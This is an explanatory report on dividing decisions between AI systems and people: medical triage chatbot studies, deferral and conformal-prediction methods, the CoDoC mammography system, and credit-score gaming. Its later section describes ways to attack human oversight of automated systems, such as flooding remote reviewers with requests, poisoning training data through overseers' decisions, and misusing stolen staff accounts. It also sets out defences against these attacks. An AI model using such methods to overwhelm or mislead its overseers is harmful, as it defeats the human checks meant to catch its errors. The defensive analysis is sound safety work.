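Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of an illness and asked what care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website. The chatbots alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in at most 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate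 the urgency.

Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated patients, results improved to 57.3%, so a developer who tests only with simulated patients may miss the problem.

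The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. They may also be better at getting missing details from users, but only a new experiment with real people can show whether that closes the gap.

In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, in *Nature Medicine*, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' commentary *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than three physicians had, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but advised some patients with impending respiratory failure to get checked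 within 24 to 48 hours.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute the 52% figure. The test had required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. They put 17 cases of their own to five other models, both in this exam format and as ordinary messages. For an asthma attack, three models picked the emergency letter in 0% to 24% of trials, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. The other two were right every time in both formats.

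The criticism is good evidence that the 52% figure does not describe ordinary conversations, but weaker evidence that the advice is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, wrote the patients' messages themselves, and used language models to judge the free-text answers. Across all 17 cases, the ordinary messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. When the researchers removed the exam instructions from the original test's prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

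A more cautious design is possible. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool made for physicians tended to overstate urgency when it made mistakes in a similar test. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each urgency level instead of writing free text. For about half of users, the best model could determine from a few early answers whether the case was an emergency, with an allowed error of 5%. An app could direct those users immediately and keep questioning the rest.

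A chatbot could also give escalation advice, a short list of warning signs shown whatever it concludes. For a headache, this might include "Call an ambulance if the pain came on suddenly and is the worst you have ever had." Someone whose first message left out the crucial symptom would still see the advice. Neither Bean and colleagues nor Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested this. The base rate also limits its usefulness. If one in 1,000 users with a headache has a bleed, and the warning sends 5% of the others to hospital, about 50 people go unnecessarily for each bleed found. That may be worth it for a bleed in the brain, but probably not for every item on a long list.

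## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should go to a person?

A nurse who raises a patient's urgency ranking corrects the machine after it has judged the case. Deferral instead means deciding beforehand whether the machine or a person will judge each case, so that people spend their time on cases where they are likely to do better than the machine. The rule for choosing those cases is simple to state, but applying it requires estimating how well a person will judge a case they have not yet seen.

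### The reject option

Engineers first studied the simpler problem of when a machine should decline to answer, without considering who takes over. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system with this *reject option*. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for declining. If the machine's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The machine should therefore decline whenever 1 − p is greater than c. If c is 0.05, it answers only when p is at least 0.95.

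*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. For example, a lender whose model overestimates applicants' chances of repaying could require more confidence for an approval than for a refusal.

### The deferral rule

A fixed cost for declining makes sense if whoever takes the rejected cases handles all of them equally well. People don't, so the rule has to compare the machine with the person on each case. If the machine decides, the organisation expects to lose L_M through the machine's errors. If a person decides, it expects to lose L_H through that person's errors, plus c for their time and the delay. It should pass the case on when

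L_M > L_H + c

The expected loss from a decision depends on how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a triage tool rates one patient as not urgent, with a 4% chance of being wrong, and another as urgent, with a 30% chance of being wrong. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed emergency as a loss of 20, the expected loss is 0.8 for the first patient and 0.3 for the second. Suppose also that a nurse's assessment would halve either loss but would itself count as a loss of 0.2. The hospital should send the first patient to the nurse, even though the tool is 96% sure about that patient, because the total loss would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. It should let the tool decide about the second, because an assessment would raise the total from 0.3 to 0.35.

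Unlike the earlier condition for a human check to help, the deferral rule does not depend on how well people can tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, as long as the person decides without seeing the machine's answer.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases of three kinds, and every error is equally bad.

| Kind of case | Number | Machine's error rate | People's error rate | Machine's errors | People's errors |
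|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 1% | 3% | 8 | 24 |
| Medium | 150 | 10% | 8% | 15 | 12 |
| Hard | 50 | 40% | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.3% | 4.6% | 43 | 46 |

The machine makes slightly fewer errors overall than people do, but dividing the cases between them produces fewer errors than either alone. If people take the hard cases, the total falls to 8 + 15 + 10 = 33 errors. If they also take the medium cases, it falls to 30.

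The last three errors take more reviews to prevent. Reviewing the hard cases prevents one error for every 5 reviews, while reviewing the medium cases prevents one for every 50. By the deferral rule, the medium cases should go to people only if a review costs less than 2% of what an error costs. If staff have time for only 50 reviews, the organisation should use them all on the hard cases and accept 33 errors.

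All of this assumes that people stay as accurate as they were when they saw every kind of case. Suppose that reviewers who see only hard cases tire or lose their sense of what a normal case looks like, and their error rate on hard cases rises from 20% to 35%. They now make 17.5 errors instead of 10, which raises the total to 40.5 and removes three-quarters of the benefit. Under the rule, hard cases still go to people, because 35% is better than the machine's 40%.

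Giving reviewers a mixture of easy and hard cases might be better, even though it wastes some of their time. If 25 of the 50 reviews go to easy cases and this keeps reviewers at their original accuracy, the total is 38.5 errors. The decline in accuracy and the remedy are both invented for this example, but Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*. They point out that switching control between person and machine adds mental load, so people may do worse than their past records suggest. Their method therefore adds a second stage of training in which the person and the machine work together, though they tried it only in a simulated driving task.

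### Learning to defer

In the example, someone had already sorted the cases and measured both error rates. In practice, a system has to learn from past records which cases to pass on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this *learning to defer*. They proved that it gives the same result as the reject option if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, and argued that this is rarely true. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. The reject option would send these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Similarly, if people in the worked example got 45% of the hard cases wrong, passing those cases on would raise total errors from 43 to 45.5.

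Madras and colleagues also considered fairness. If a loan officer is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's applications to the officer, even when it is unsure about them.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a practical way to train a model together with the rule for when to pass a case to a person. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "pass to a person", and the outputs add up to 1. Each training record contains the case, the right answer and the person's decision. Training raises the output for the right answer and, if the person was right, the output for passing.

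Let q be the probability that the person is right about a case. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each answer approaches that answer's probability divided by 1 + q, and the output for passing the case to the person approaches q / (1 + q). Because every output is divided by 1 + q, passing has the highest output exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. For example, if a patient has a 60% chance of being urgent and the nurse is right about such patients 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33 for urgent, 0.22 for not urgent and 0.44 for passing.

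Training a model first and adding a deferral rule later can give a worse result than planning for deferral during training, because a model with limited capacity may use it on cases that people already handle well. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, 70 of them adults, and its nurse is right about every adult but only 60% of the children. A simple model trained alone does best by concentrating on the adults, and gets 95% of adults and 60% of children right. The hospital then sends the adults to the nurse and gets 12 of the 30 children wrong on average, whether the nurse or the model decides. A model trained with the nurse's records could concentrate on the children. If it gets 95% of them right and the nurse handles the adults, the hospital makes 1.5 errors on average.

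However, the specialised model is a poor fallback when the nurse is away. If it gets only 60% of adults right, it makes about 30 errors across all 100 patients, compared with about 16 for the model trained alone. Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited, so the advantage may be small for a large modern model.

### When one party should not decide alone

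When a machine defers a whole case to a person, its own analysis of the case goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a machine that analyses vital signs while a clinician learns the patient's history from talking to the patient. If the diagnosis depends on both, even the best deferral rule can do worse than a model that receives the history from the clinician and combines it with the vital signs. Asking a person for one fact may also take less time than asking for a decision.

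Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested the reverse arrangement, in which the person always decides and the machine gives advice only in some cases. They had 1,096 people online estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release. A learned policy showed the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be better than the person's own first estimate. On the scale used in the loan experiment, where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.781 with this selective advice, 0.770 when they always received advice after their own estimate, and 0.719 with no advice. Participants accepted 74% of the selective advice, but only 31% of the advice when it was always given.

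The algorithm alone still did better, at about 0.80. But when the researchers used the known outcomes to give advice only where the algorithm was actually more accurate, people scored 0.825 and beat the algorithm. The learned policy chose correctly whether to advise in 74% of cases, so much of the remaining gain depends on improving that choice.

### Prediction sets

A machine can also share a decision by narrowing down the possible answers and leaving a person to choose among them. *Conformal prediction* produces sets of possible answers with a guarantee about how often they contain the right one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the common version in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. It works with any model and needs a separate set of cases with known answers, called the calibration set.

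Suppose a hospital wants the tool's set of possible urgency categories to contain the right one at least 90% of the time, and has 99 calibration cases. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right category. It then takes the 90th smallest score as the cut-off, since 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. A patient with 70% for category 3, 20% for category 2 and 10% for category 4 gets the set "2 or 3". A patient with 95% for category 4 gets only "4". The hospital could let the tool decide when the set has one category and ask a nurse when it has more.

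The method works because a new patient's score is equally likely to rank anywhere when sorted with the 99 old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets.

A set of possible labels can include the right answer when the model's single best guess is wrong. In four cancer classification tasks in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples that the model misclassified. Sets need to be small to be useful, since a set that lists every possible diagnosis always contains the right one. In a randomised trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage.

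Designers also have to decide whether people may choose an answer outside the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites 2023 work by Straitouri and colleagues in which people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But under that rule, a nurse who knows that the right category is missing cannot enter it, so final accuracy can never exceed the share of sets that contain the right answer. If a hospital forces nurses to choose from sets with a 90% guarantee, and the sets miss the right answer as often as the guarantee allows, at least one decision in ten will be wrong.

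### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all patients and all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, a particular hospital's coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. With 999, the range narrows to 88–92%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each patient or each group. If 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and their sets contain the right answer 97% of the time, the sets for the other 100 could contain it only 27% of the time and the average would still be 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) points out that even an ideal expert, who always recognises the right answer when it is in the set, would be right about rare conditions only as often as the sets include them. Developers can set a separate guarantee for each group, but they need enough calibration cases from every group.

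For deferral, the most important gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't apply separately to the cases the machine keeps. Suppose the tool gives a single category to 600 of 1,000 patients and acts on it. A 90% guarantee allows 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the right answer, and all 100 could be among those 600. The tool would then be wrong about one in six of the patients whom no nurse checks, while still meeting its guarantee.

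It is hard to guarantee a limit on rare, serious errors. A hospital would need 299 severe cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such cases are handled wrongly. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested such guarantees in three medical imaging settings and could support some overall limits of 5% on severe errors, but none of 1%. After correcting for making several claims at once, it had too few severe cases to support the 1% limit even if the system had made no errors.

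The guarantee fails under distribution shift, when new cases differ from the old ones, for instance in an epidemic or after a hospital buys a new scanner. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that reweight old cases or keep adjusting the cut-off, but these require knowing what changed or finding out quickly which sets were wrong. Someone also has to define what counts as a right answer. For chest X-ray reports, *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) found that changing the criterion for an acceptable report changed both the coverage and the size of the sets.

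### CoDoC

The best-known test of deferral with doctors' real decisions is CoDoC, which Google researchers and others published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier version, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes a small program that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. The program learns from the AI's confidence score in each past case, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease, but it doesn't use the image itself. From these data, it estimates the scores at which the clinician has been more reliable than the AI. Typically, it accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician for scores in between.

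The researchers used mammograms from 25,856 British women to compare CoDoC with the usual practice of two readers and an arbitrator. Both found about the same share of cancers (68.3% with CoDoC and 67.6% without). With CoDoC, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. According to the summary, false positives fell by 25%, although these rounded specificities imply about 20%.

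CoDoC did less well on tuberculosis, where it chose between radiologists and each of five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It improved on three of the systems but not on the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have succeeded, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it use up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even with this unfair advantage, it had almost nothing to gain. A confidence score cannot guide deferral if the radiologists are no better than the AI at any level of the score. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

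CoDoC also improved the sensitivity or specificity of every British reader, including readers whose decisions it had not been trained on. In one of the US datasets, it matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But that test set contained only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered sensitivity by over three percentage points.

All of the decisions came from old records. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the research as "purely theoretical", with none of it done in real clinical settings. The doctors in the records had read every kind of case. Their accuracy could change if a hospital sent them only the uncertain ones, as in the worked example.

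### Tests since CoDoC

Later studies mostly have the same strength and gap. Verboom and colleagues tested a deferral rule on 41,469 Dutch screening mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI cleared or recalled a woman by itself only when its estimate had low uncertainty, and two radiologists read the rest. Healthcare in Europe reports that the rule would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to ordinary double reading. It would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38%, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). In RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, Verboom said the next step should ideally be a prospective trial, and radiology was "not there yet" on sending women home without a radiologist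 seeing their images.

Two studies of liver disease found that dividing work between people and a model reduced the workload. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Splitting the work between them reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of dividing liver cancer screening. The best one reduced the workload by 54.5% and raised specificity without a meaningful loss of sensitivity.

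Whether the machine or the person reviews a case first may also matter. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied chest X-rays of patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and deferred to a physician if unsure, and 82.4% when the physician read first and deferred to the AI. The AI alone was 84.7% accurate, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the study is weak evidence that adding the physician helped.

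Routine practice has been more cautious than these simulations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 12 German screening sites that used an AI system between 2021 and 2023. Under the national guideline, two radiologists still read each woman's mammograms independently, so the study can show whether AI helps radiologists, but not whether it could safely decide some cases without them.

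### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

A deferral rule can send a case to a person only if it classifies the case as difficult. Suppose 20 of the 800 apparently easy cases in the worked example come from a new type of scanner. The machine gets half of them wrong but reports 99% confidence, so none reaches a reviewer. This adds about 10 errors, as many as the reviewers of the hard cases prevent.

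Better estimates of uncertainty can let a system send fewer cases to a person. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) reports that adding such an estimate reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36%, with equal performance, in detecting fluid around the lungs. But an estimate learned from old scanners may be wrong about a new one, so it is safer to check operating limits first and send every case from an unapproved scanner to a person, whatever the confidence score.

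A deferral rule can also hide the system's errors from the people who maintain it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns the right answer only after an expert has reviewed a case. If a few lucky results lead the system to overestimate its accuracy on some type of case, it stops deferring those cases and never receives the answers that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm assumes the worst accuracy compatible with the evidence so far, so it defers more at first and keeps collecting answers until the evidence justifies stopping.

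### Too little data on each person

Applying the rule requires knowing the error rate of whoever will take the case, and organisations seldom do. If five reviewers share the 50 hard cases in the example, each sees 10, so it takes 2,000 cases in total for each to review 20 hard ones. A reviewer who gets 5 of those 20 wrong could have a true error rate from 9% to 49%. The machine's rate is 40%, so the organisation still can't tell whether this reviewer is better.

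Madras and colleagues propose pooling records from many people, and CoDoC's results with unfamiliar readers suggest that this can work, but pooling hides differences between individuals. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have extended the theory to choosing among several experts, which requires still more records. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use prediction sets to select whose answers to combine on each image. They tested this in a simulation with real people's labels for everyday pictures. Many people had labelled the same image, whereas few banks or hospitals have many people's judgments on the same case.

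A person's error rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system takes into account whether the expert's most recent checked answer was right. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time, it consistently did better than ordinary learning to defer.

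Recent feedback is often unavailable in practice. The British data for CoDoC used 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer, which is far too long to wait to detect that a radiologist is tired. A simpler version in Mou and colleagues' paper uses only the position of a case in the working session, which a hospital always knows.

### Limited staff and requests that arrive together

A limit of 50 reviews per 1,000 cases is adequate only if hard cases arrive at their usual rate. If an outbreak, for example, raises the number of hard cases in a day's 1,000 from 50 to 150, staff can still review only 50, and the machine has to decide the other 100.

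| Day | Hard cases | Reviews | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Outbreak, enough staff | 150 | 150 | 52 |
| Outbreak, usual staff | 150 | 50 | 72 |

The penalty for asking a person, c, therefore cannot be constant. Saketos and colleagues include the length of the queue in it, because each deferred case delays those behind it. In the worked example, suppose c is 1% of the penalty for an error when the queue is empty, and each waiting case adds another 0.5%. With an empty queue, both medium and hard cases are worth deferring. With 10 cases waiting, c is 6% and only hard cases are worth deferring. With 40 waiting, c is 21%, which is more than the 20 percentage points that a reviewer gains on a hard case, so the machine decides every case.

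In tests on question-answering data, a rule that ignored the queue of questions waiting for experts did much worse than one that accounted for it when the experts could not keep up. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could answer every question before the next arrived. In the model, experts are always right, so it leaves out mistakes they might make by hurrying when the queue is long.

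Minimising the average loss in this way can leave the machine to decide the cases it handles worst when people are busiest. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a triage tool that is wrong 40% of the time should not start setting patients' priority because the nurses are busy. When no person is free and the machine is too unreliable to decide, the rule needs a third option, the fallback state. A hospital can treat an unreviewed patient as urgent until someone is free, but a driverless car that waits may block the road, as happened during the San Francisco blackout.

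## How can the interaction be attacked, and how is it secured?

The San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's remote agents. An attacker could try to stop the cars by causing the same overload deliberately, without tampering with the driving software. Security therefore has to cover the people who help or check a system, the information they see and the authority they hold, as well as the model.

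### Where someone could interfere

An attacker can change the data that a model reads, and if the overseer relies on the same data, the change may mislead both. An attacker can also block, delay or forge messages between a machine and its helper. Someone who takes over a staff account, such as a loan officer's, gains that person's authority, which a dishonest officer already has. Reviewers can handle only so many cases, so a flood of requests or false alarms can keep them from the real ones even if nobody is deceived.

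*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary for attacks on models published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal. An *availability* attack keeps others from using the system when they need it, an *integrity* attack makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a *privacy* attack extracts information about the model or its training data. The vocabulary also distinguishes *poisoning*, which corrupts the data or the model during training, from *evasion*, which alters the inputs to a trained model. It further classifies attacks by what the attacker controls and how much they know about the system.

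Attackers can poison a model through its overseers, whose decisions often become training data. Motional told Senator Markey that driving paths reviewed by its remote agents can become "high-confidence training data". Training on these paths can reduce how often cars need help, but bad advice from one stolen account could later affect the whole fleet.

NIST's taxonomy says little about attacks on the people who check a model. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity, and its index has no class for deceiving, exhausting or impersonating a reviewer. Its availability attacks include inputs that waste a computer's time, but it doesn't extend the idea to reviewers. This gap matters because Vassilev and colleagues warn that many defences for models have no theoretical guarantee, which is a reason to have a person check the model. That person may not be able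 to help, since the changes in an evasion attack are often too small for people to see.

### Gaming by applicants

Decision subjects can also change the data about themselves, often legally. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies *gaming*, or gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. In its example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can then improve their child's chances of admission by buying books that nobody reads.

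They model this as a game with two moves. The lender publishes a rule f that accepts or refuses each applicant based on her data. An applicant with data x can then change it to y at a cost c(x, y). She makes the lowest-cost change that gets her accepted, as long as that cost is less than the value of acceptance to her. The lender anticipates this and looks for the rule that makes the right decision for the most applicants, judged by their original data.

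Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Approval is worth 305 dollars to each applicant, and applicants can raise their scores for 10 dollars a point, for example by paying fees to open accounts they don't need. Someone with a score of 570 can reach 600 for 300 dollars, so everyone with a score from 570 to 599 gains by doing this. The extra points do not make anyone more likely to repay.

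Suppose 100 applicants have original scores of 570 to 599 and a 14% risk of default, and another 100 have scores of 600 to 629 and an 8% risk. The scores are evenly spread, and one applicant in five cannot afford extra points. If the lender earns 1,000 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, as before, it expects to lose 400 dollars on each loan to the lower group and earn 200 on each loan to the upper group.

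| Cut-off | Loans | Lender's expected profit | Upper group's spending on points | Upper group refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, nobody games | 100 | 20,000 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| 600, with gaming | 180 | −12,000 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| 615, with gaming | 130 | 2,000 dollars | 3,200 dollars | 10 |
| 630, with gaming | 80 | 16,000 dollars | 12,400 dollars | 20 |

Raising the cut-off to 630 keeps out the lower group, because even someone with a score of 599 would need 31 points, which cost more than the loan is worth. The lender recovers most of its profit. But applicants in the upper group now pay up to 300 dollars for an approval that used to be free, and the 20 who cannot pay get no loan, although about 18 of them would have repaid.

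Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved that this conflict arises generally when changing the data does not change the outcome being predicted. Under fairly broad assumptions about costs, a lender that becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming also raises the average cost that creditworthy people must bear to be accepted. They suggest choosing a cut-off between the two extremes, like the 615 in the table, based on how much each side's losses matter.

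The burden can also fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cut-off would put more of the burden on them. The size of the burden is unclear because the researchers assumed how hard it is to gain each point instead of measuring it.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that subsidising the cost for poorer applicants can leave both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group worse off on average, because the lender responds with a stricter cut-off. In the example, if a charity paid half the price of every point, the lender would have to raise its cut-off to 660 to keep out the same people. Applicants with scores from 630 to 659, who previously needed no extra points, would then have to buy some.

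### Rules that are harder to game

A lender could keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Secrecy also makes recourse harder for honest borrowers. Companies often combine secrecy with regular retraining. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports simulations in which retraining could perform poorly and take a long time to settle, or never settle.

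Their alternative is to give less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake. They tested it with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that imitated lenders who base credit limits on phone use. They first paid participants to change particular habits, to measure how difficult each was to change. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and text messages were easier than calls. They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income.

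When participants learned how the rule worked, the ordinary models' predictive performance fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the models that allowed for faking. However, the models that allowed for faking fit behaviour less well when nobody was faking. Björkegren and colleagues paid small rewards instead of making loans, so borrowers with more to gain and years to learn the rule might reduce the models' performance further.

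Calculating the best rule can also be difficult. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for costs like those in the example, where a given score costs the same however someone reaches it. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can exist unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that there is probably no efficient way to find even a rule that no small change would improve. Both results concern worst cases, which a lender with a simple scorecard may never encounter.

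### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant can raise her credit score by paying off a debt, which also makes her more likely to repay a new loan, or by opening an unnecessary account, which only games the rule. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers applicants who can do both. The lender sees only the resulting data, but whether the applicant will repay depends on how she raised her score.

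One solution is to score only the features that cause the outcome. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) contrast income, which may affect whether someone can repay, with education, which may only reflect social background. If the lender scores income, applicants have to earn more to raise their scores, which can benefit both sides. The conflict that Milli and colleagues proved need not arise here, because their proof assumes that changing the data does not make applicants more likely to repay.

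In the model of Góis and colleagues, a demanding rule based on causes can even eliminate errors. This works only if hidden circumstances matter just within a limited range of the scored features and every applicant is able to improve enough to get beyond that range. Many borrowers cannot just decide to earn more. The researchers tested their theory only on synthetic data, and a real lender would also have to find out which features causally affect repayment. If it stopped using education, it would lose any information education had provided about applicants who were not gaming the system.

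### What each defence protects

Checking documents for forgery does not stop applicants from gaming the system by opening extra accounts, because the accounts are real. Other defences have similar limits, so organisations need several.

| Defence | Mainly protects against | Can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second source | False or altered data | An error that both sources share |
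| Check on the data's origin | Forged or altered records | Genuine data that is wrong or gamed |
| Authenticated, limited commands | Impostors and excessive authority | Bad advice within the limits |
| Second person's approval | One stolen account or one dishonest employee | Evidence that misleads both people |
| Priority lane for urgent requests | Overloaded reviewers | False requests that look urgent |
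| Tamper-evident log | Hidden changes to the record | The harmful act itself |
| Fallback state that needs no link | Blocked or lost communication | Trouble caused by many systems stopping at once |

A second source is useful only if the same person cannot easily change both. A lender learns little by comparing an applicant's payslip with a bank statement the applicant also supplied, and more by asking the employer. A car can compare its camera image with a stored map, and a nurse can take a pulse again by hand. Adding sources also produces more disagreements between them, and the designer needs a rule for whether the system should stop, ask or carry on in each case.

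To check the origin of data, a system can require a digital signature, which shows who sent a record and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature does not show that the record is true, because a hospital monitor with a loose sensor will still sign a wrong reading.

In letters to Markey, including Interiano's for Aurora, seven driverless vehicle companies described how they restrict remote staff. Waymo and Tesla require a physical device as part of the login. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, which makes it harder for an attacker to record a valid "proceed" command and resend it later. Waymo limits each agent's account to the functions for which the agent has passed training, and agents cannot access the system that enforces this. Tesla's agents cannot choose which car they connect to because software assigns the car. These controls limit what an intruder could do with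 a stolen account, but they would not have prevented the mistake in the Austin school bus case, which an authorised agent made.

None of the letters mentions requiring two people to approve a dangerous action. This would be too slow for routine requests, but it suits rare changes that affect many people, such as altering a bank's approval threshold, switching off a safeguard or sending one instruction to every car in a district. Neither approver should be able to create or reset the other's account, or one dishonest person could supply both approvals.

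An operator can reserve some of its reviewers' capacity for urgent requests. In the earlier queue example, with 70 agents and 30-second answers, it could set aside 10 agents for cars that block an emergency vehicle. They could answer 20 such requests a minute however long the ordinary queue became. The other 60 agents could answer 120 requests a minute, compared with 140 for all 70. This works only if a sender cannot get priority just by claiming that a request is urgent. The operator could, for instance, give priority to requests from verified fire crews and limit how many requests it accepts from any one source.

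In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match, provided someone outside the system has kept a copy of the latest code. A useful log also records what the person saw. May Mobility records its agents' screens, which could help an investigator tell a careless answer from a reasonable answer to a misleading picture.

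A fallback state should not depend on the connection that has failed. Waymo's cars can continue to a suitable stopping place if they lose contact with staff. Similarly, a hospital's triage desk should be able to work without the tool, so nurses have to keep practising triage unaided.

### Rules for vehicles and medical devices

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing security risks during development and production and for as long as the vehicles remain in use. The certificate is valid for at most three years. For each type of vehicle, manufacturers must assess the risks (including those from outside systems), test the vehicle's protections and provide data that lets investigators analyse attacks. They must also report to the approval authority at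 least once a year.

These requirements correspond closely to the international standard ISO 21434, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The United States does not apply the UN regulation, but Tesla told Markey that its security framework is certified to ISO 21434.

UNECE recognises that people can be a weak point, but treats them as a way into the vehicle's electronics. Its list of threats includes staff who abuse their privileges, and owners, operators or engineers whom an attacker tricks into helping. The list does not cover overwhelming remote agents with requests or misleading them with a real but confusing scene, and the regulation sets no minimum number of agents.

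Changes under discussion seem unlikely to fill this gap. In September 2026, the responsible UN group was reviewing proposals about vehicles built in several stages, approval authorities and component approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs reported in July that the group also planned to review the security provisions of the new global rules on automated driving.

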